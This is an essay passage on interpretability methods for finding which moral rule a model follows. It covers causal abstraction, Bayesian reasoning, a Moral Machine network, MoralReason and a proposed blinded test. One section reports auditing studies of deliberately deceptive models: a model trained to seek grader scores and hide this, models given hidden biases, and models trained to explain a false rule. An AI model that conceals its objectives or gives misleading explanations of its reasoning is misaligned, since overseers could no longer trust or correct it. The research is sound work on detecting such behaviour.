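No published study seems to have used causal abstraction to test whether a network computes a moral rule. In the closest work on language models, Liga and colleagues located attention heads that affect verdicts, and Yu and colleagues steered answers along activation directions, but neither group wrote down an algorithm and tested its predictions.

*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) reports a "causal intervention", but on the scenarios rather than the network. The study used a model that chooses between two outcomes affecting different characters. Across 20,000 artificial scenarios, it estimated how much each character's presence changed the model's preference, adjusting for group size. The estimated effects for pregnant women and criminals differed by 22 percentage points, and the study concludes that the model has learned a hierarchy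 of moral worth independent of utilitarian considerations.

That goes too far, because a utilitarian might count a pregnancy as a second life or expect a criminal to do harm later. An average effect for each character also doesn't show how the model combines several considerations, which is what distinguishes A from B.

Causal abstraction could test this directly. Researchers would write stories for all eight combinations of M, L and K in many settings, and check that a model gives stable verdicts that fit A or B. They would then search for a rotation that isolates the wrongs in a story, swapping in activations only from source stories with at most one wrong. A and B make the same predictions for these swaps, so the search could not favour either rule.

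The researchers would make the decisive swaps last, copying the wrongs from stories with both a lie and a victim into stories where someone averts a catastrophe. An answer of "permitted" would favour A, and "forbidden" would favour B. The model's answers should also match its ordinary verdicts on stories with all three features. If they did not, the rotation probably missed something. It would help to know how often this procedure picks the right rule in models whose rule is known.

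Even a clear result for B would not rule out every rival. Consider rule C, which forbids an act if (M or L) and not K, and also if M and L are both true. Under C, averting a catastrophe can justify lying or using someone, but never lying to someone in order to use him. C gives the same verdicts as B in all eight cases, and the decisive swaps would give the same results. To tell the two rules apart, researchers would need a new kind of story and a version of B that covers it. Suppose the captain tells two lies to avert a catastrophe and uses nobody. As it stands, B records only whether a lie is told, so it permits this, as C does. But if we extend B to count each lie as a separate wrong, its score is 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, so it forbids the act, while C still permits it.

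## Testing the methods on models whose rule is known

When researchers report that an ordinary language model follows some rule, they have no known answer to check the report against. But they can train another model on a rule they choose, apply the same method to it, and see whether they recover the rule. Doctors judge a blood test similarly, by how often it comes back positive in people known to have the disease and in people known not to. If a method regularly misses rules that researchers trained into a model, its result on an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model follows a particular rule.

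### How far a finding should move us

Bayes' rule has a form that suits this comparison. If H₁ and H₂ are rival principles and E is a finding, then

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the finding is under each principle. Multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds.

Suppose a model follows either act utilitarianism or a constraint on killing as a means, and that the two are equally likely. Researchers find a component that is sensitive to the number of lives saved. A model needs this information to follow either principle, so the finding might have a probability of 0.95 under utilitarianism and 0.90 under the constraint. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so the finding raises the probability of utilitarianism from 50% to about 51%.

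Suppose instead that changing the model's representation of whether a death is a means does not change its verdicts. If this result has a probability of 0.80 under utilitarianism and 0.10 under the constraint, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the probability of utilitarianism rises from 1/2 to 8/9, or about 89%.

These probabilities are invented, and researchers who study ordinary models can usually only guess the real ones. They could estimate them by training models on each principle. If the second result appeared in 80 of 100 models trained on utilitarianism and in 10 of 100 trained on the constraint, researchers could use 0.80 and 0.10 with some confidence. Ten models of each kind would be too few, because results of eight in ten and one in ten could well come from true rates of 65% and 20%, which would raise the probability of utilitarianism to only 76%.

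Few studies of moral judgment have a known answer to check their results against. Raimondi and colleagues knew that fine-tuning had strengthened a bias in their models, but they did not know which rule the models had learned.

### A small network trained on people's choices

*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* describes a network with 104,000 parameters, small enough to examine closely. Its training data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human decisions on whom a self-driving car should spare.

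The network takes 46 tokens as input, 23 for each of two groups. Each token combines a type of character, such as a doctor or a criminal, with how many there are and which group they are in. Two layers, with two attention heads each, gather this information into a summary token, and a final step turns the summary into a preference for one group. The network's choices matched people's in 77% of the scenarios held out from training.

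The study estimated each character's effect on the choice and also looked for where particular biases arise, by measuring how closely each head's attention tracked a bias. Favouring law-abiding people over criminals correlated with attention in the first layer, and favouring humans over animals correlated with attention in the second. The study concludes that the network identifies criminals early and compares humans with animals later. This may be right, but the analysis did not change anything inside the network, and attention can vary with a bias without causing it.

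A further analysis intervened on the network by removing neurons. The researchers first worked out a weight for each character from the network's choices between pairs, counting a man as 1. They predicted that the network would spare the group with the higher total weight, and this was right 92% of the time, compared with 78% for always naming the more common answer. They then searched the second layer for neurons that carry the comparison between the totals, and found 45 out of 256. A simple classifier could identify the heavier group from these neurons with 95% accuracy, but removing them lowered the network's agreement with the weighted sum only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. So the 45 neurons contribute something to the network's choices, but other parts of the network must either contribute more or be able to compensate when these neurons are removed.

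"Spare the group with the higher total weight" is a definite rule, but nobody can tell whether the researchers identified the right one, because the training data are human choices and not a stated principle. People with many different moral views made those choices, and the network may have learned a compromise that none of them would accept. The input also has no token for whether a death is a means of saving others, so the network could not have learned a constraint on harm as a means even if everyone in the experiment had followed one.

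The design would still make a good test. Researchers could train the same small network on choices generated from a stated rule, such as "spare the larger group, but never sacrifice a child for an adult", and see whether their analysis recovers the exception.

### Models trained on named moral theories

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained three separate versions of the language model Qwen3-4B, one each on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They started with 680 dilemmas, each with two options, and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason its way to a choice under each theory. The theories led to different choices in 171 dilemmas. An and Du used 119 of these for training and kept 50 for testing.

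During training, a version earned 3 points for choosing the option that matched its theory, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with its theory, up to 2 points. The test prompts did not mention any theory.

An and Du give each version three scores, one per theory, which add up to 1. Before this training, the model scored 0.21 for utilitarianism, 0.21 for deontology and 0.59 for virtue ethics. After it, the utilitarian version scored 0.96 for utilitarianism and the deontological version scored 0.66 for deontology. The virtue version did not improve.

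These scores come from a formula called a softmax, which can turn modest differences into large ones, so they are not percentages of matching verdicts. With the formula's temperature set to 0.1, for example, a version whose choices matched utilitarianism 70% of the time and each of the other theories 40% of the time would score 0.91. An and Du also report the best score each version reached at any point in training, measured on the test dilemmas themselves. The deontological version peaked halfway through training and then got worse, so its 0.66 is probably a little high.

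Even a perfect score would show only that a version's verdicts conform to the labels. An and Du define each theory by the set of options that fit it, so a model that reaches those options in some other way would score as well as one that follows the theory. In one of their dilemmas, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the label for the other two theories is to refuse. A model that had only learned to choose whichever option breaks a familiar rule would match the utilitarian label here. It might match many of the other utilitarian labels too, since utilitarianism tends to differ from the other theories in cases like this.

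The versions' written reasoning doesn't establish whether they reasoned from the theory or used a shortcut either, because training rewarded them for using the right words. An and Du capped that reward so that it could never make up for the wrong choice. But a version that chose by a shortcut and then added the right words would still get the full 5 points, the same as one that reasoned from the theory.

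A simple follow-up would be to ask the utilitarian version about a wounded soldier who will never fight again. Killing him would do no good, so a utilitarian would refuse, but a model that favours breaking rules might not. Researchers could also look inside the three versions, which An and Du did not do.

### Recovering what someone else planted

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and others, is the closest test so far of whether investigators can find an objective planted in a model. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the program that grades answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

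This is encouraging, but it does not show how much interpretability contributed. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used in the game. A hidden objective of this kind is also easier to notice than a moral principle, because any odd behaviour gives investigators a lead. A utilitarian model and a model with a constraint would both give unremarkable answers to most moral questions.

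Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent, instead of human teams, investigated each version 16 times with each tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

With ordinary conversation alone, at least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model, by having another model write many pieces of text for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, while two prompt-only tools raised it to 15.

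In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted explicit rules, which makes their study more relevant to moral principles. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no from ten facts. Each version's rule used one to four of them. For example, a version might answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some versions learned to explain their real rule, some to explain a false one, and some to give no explanation.

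An AI agent saw ten answers from one version of the model and the output of one tool, then had to predict that version's answers to new cases. When the version explained its real rule, asking it about the rule worked at least as well as any tool that examined the model's internals. When it did not, tools based on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each fact would affect the answer, improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and a method for tracing circuits did not reliably help.

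Zhong and colleagues suggest that the less successful tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, not which ones decided the answer. That would be a serious problem in moral cases, because every trolley story mentions deaths, whether or not the model's verdict depends on how they happen. The versions with false explanations also show that a model can follow one rule while producing fluent explanations that cite another.

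Telling two known rules apart can be hard even outside morality. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) reports a test in which a classifier used numerical summaries of models to predict which of two alternative rules in a fictional game they had learned. Its balanced accuracy was 45.8%, no better than guessing. Other methods might have done better, but this one could not have shown which rule an ordinary model had learned.

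### A blinded test of two moral rules

No published study seems to have tested whether investigators can tell apart models that were given rival moral principles. Rules A and B from the previous section would suit such a test, because they disagree only when someone both lies and uses a victim to avert a catastrophe, which A permits and B forbids.

The experiment could go as follows:

1. Train 20 models on A and 20 on B, starting from the same language model. Every verdict in the training data concerns a case on which A and B agree.
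2. Give the models to investigators who do not know which is which. They may examine and alter the models' activity, but may not use any story on which the rules disagree.
3. Have the investigators write down which rule each model follows, and so how it will judge the captain who deceives a passenger and uses him to save a city.
4. Ask the models about new stories of that kind, and compare their answers with the predictions.

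In the first step, the two groups can't learn only from verdicts on which A and B agree, because their training would then be identical and it would make no sense to say that one group had learned A. The researchers have to add something that distinguishes the rules, such as documents that explain one of them without applying it to a case with both wrongs. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in a similar way, using documents that described them. The documents for A and B should use much the same vocabulary, or investigators might identify a model from traces of a word like "outweigh". The models' answers in the last step would also show whether the training had worked.

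Someone who guessed would identify the rule correctly for about half of the 40 models, and would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time. A high score would not by itself show that looking inside the models had helped, because the answers alone could reveal the rule. For example, a model that follows B might be more confident that an act is wrong when it involves two wrongs than when it involves one, and investigators could notice this from its answers. A second group of investigators should therefore see the models' answers but not their internal activity.

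Zhong and colleagues prove a result that makes the purpose of this comparison precise. Let Y be a model's answer to a new case X, D the answers that investigators have already seen, V the model's own explanation, and W the output of a tool. Adding W can improve the best possible accuracy by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about Y that the other information does not. If W reveals nothing new, the improvement is zero, however interesting the output looks.

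Researchers could also use the results to estimate the probabilities in Bayes' rule. If the investigators answered "B" for 16 of the 20 models trained on B and for 2 of the 20 trained on A, a "B" answer would have a likelihood ratio of about 8 in favour of B over A. The test should include some models that follow neither rule, such as ones that have memorised separate verdicts, so that the researchers learn how often their method reports A or B when both are wrong.

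### Whether planted rules are a fair test

A rule that researchers add to a finished model may not be stored in the same way as one that a model learns in ordinary training. If so, a method that works well on added rules could still work badly on learned ones, which are the rules it is meant to find.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easy the quirk is to find. They trained three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into small language models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to find in some models than in others. It was often among the hardest to find when it was added by modifying a stage of the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real model would acquire a quirk.

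They also trained other models only on the outputs of models with a quirk. An investigator then tried to identify the quirk using activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The investigator succeeded 41.1% of the time on the original models but only 16.3% of the time on the models trained on their outputs.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, a model misread a line of code because two of its variables were named "max" and "min", and it almost never made the mistake after the researchers renamed them. Another model had to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading hidden states, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped investigators with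 planted quirks.

Karvonen and colleagues think that planted quirks stand out because they add something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word that is active in the hidden states but appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. In a moral case, the output might similarly list "death", "push" and "wrong" without showing how the model combines them.

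They allowed only tools that read a model's activity, so their result is not evidence against activation patching or causal abstraction, which involve changing it. They ruled out such changes because making them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the tools were supposed to help predict.

Planting can also make a rule harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, showed that training a model on one narrow behaviour can damage its other abilities. They retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* on the same rules with a gentler method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. One tool they tried, the logit lens, converts hidden states directly into words. It improved most at finding the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument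 that a method that struggles with simple planted rules is unlikely to succeed in harder, realistic cases, because some failures may be due to damage to the model.

The objection therefore affects how much weight a result deserves, in either direction. Suppose investigators answer "B" for 80% of models trained on B and 10% of models trained on A, but the corresponding rates for ordinary models are 50% and 40%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 8 to 1.25, and an answer of "B" raises the probability of B from 50% to 56% instead of 89%.

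Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a method on models trained in many different ways, which would also help with moral rules. Researchers could also avoid planting a rule at all, by training a hundred small networks from scratch on the seven kinds of case where A and B agree and changing only the random starting numbers. Some networks might then permit the captain's act and others forbid it. Investigators would have to predict how each network generalises from the same training data, with no traces of documents or special training to guide them. If they could do this reliably, the objection would be much weaker for small networks, though language models learn about morality from far more varied text.
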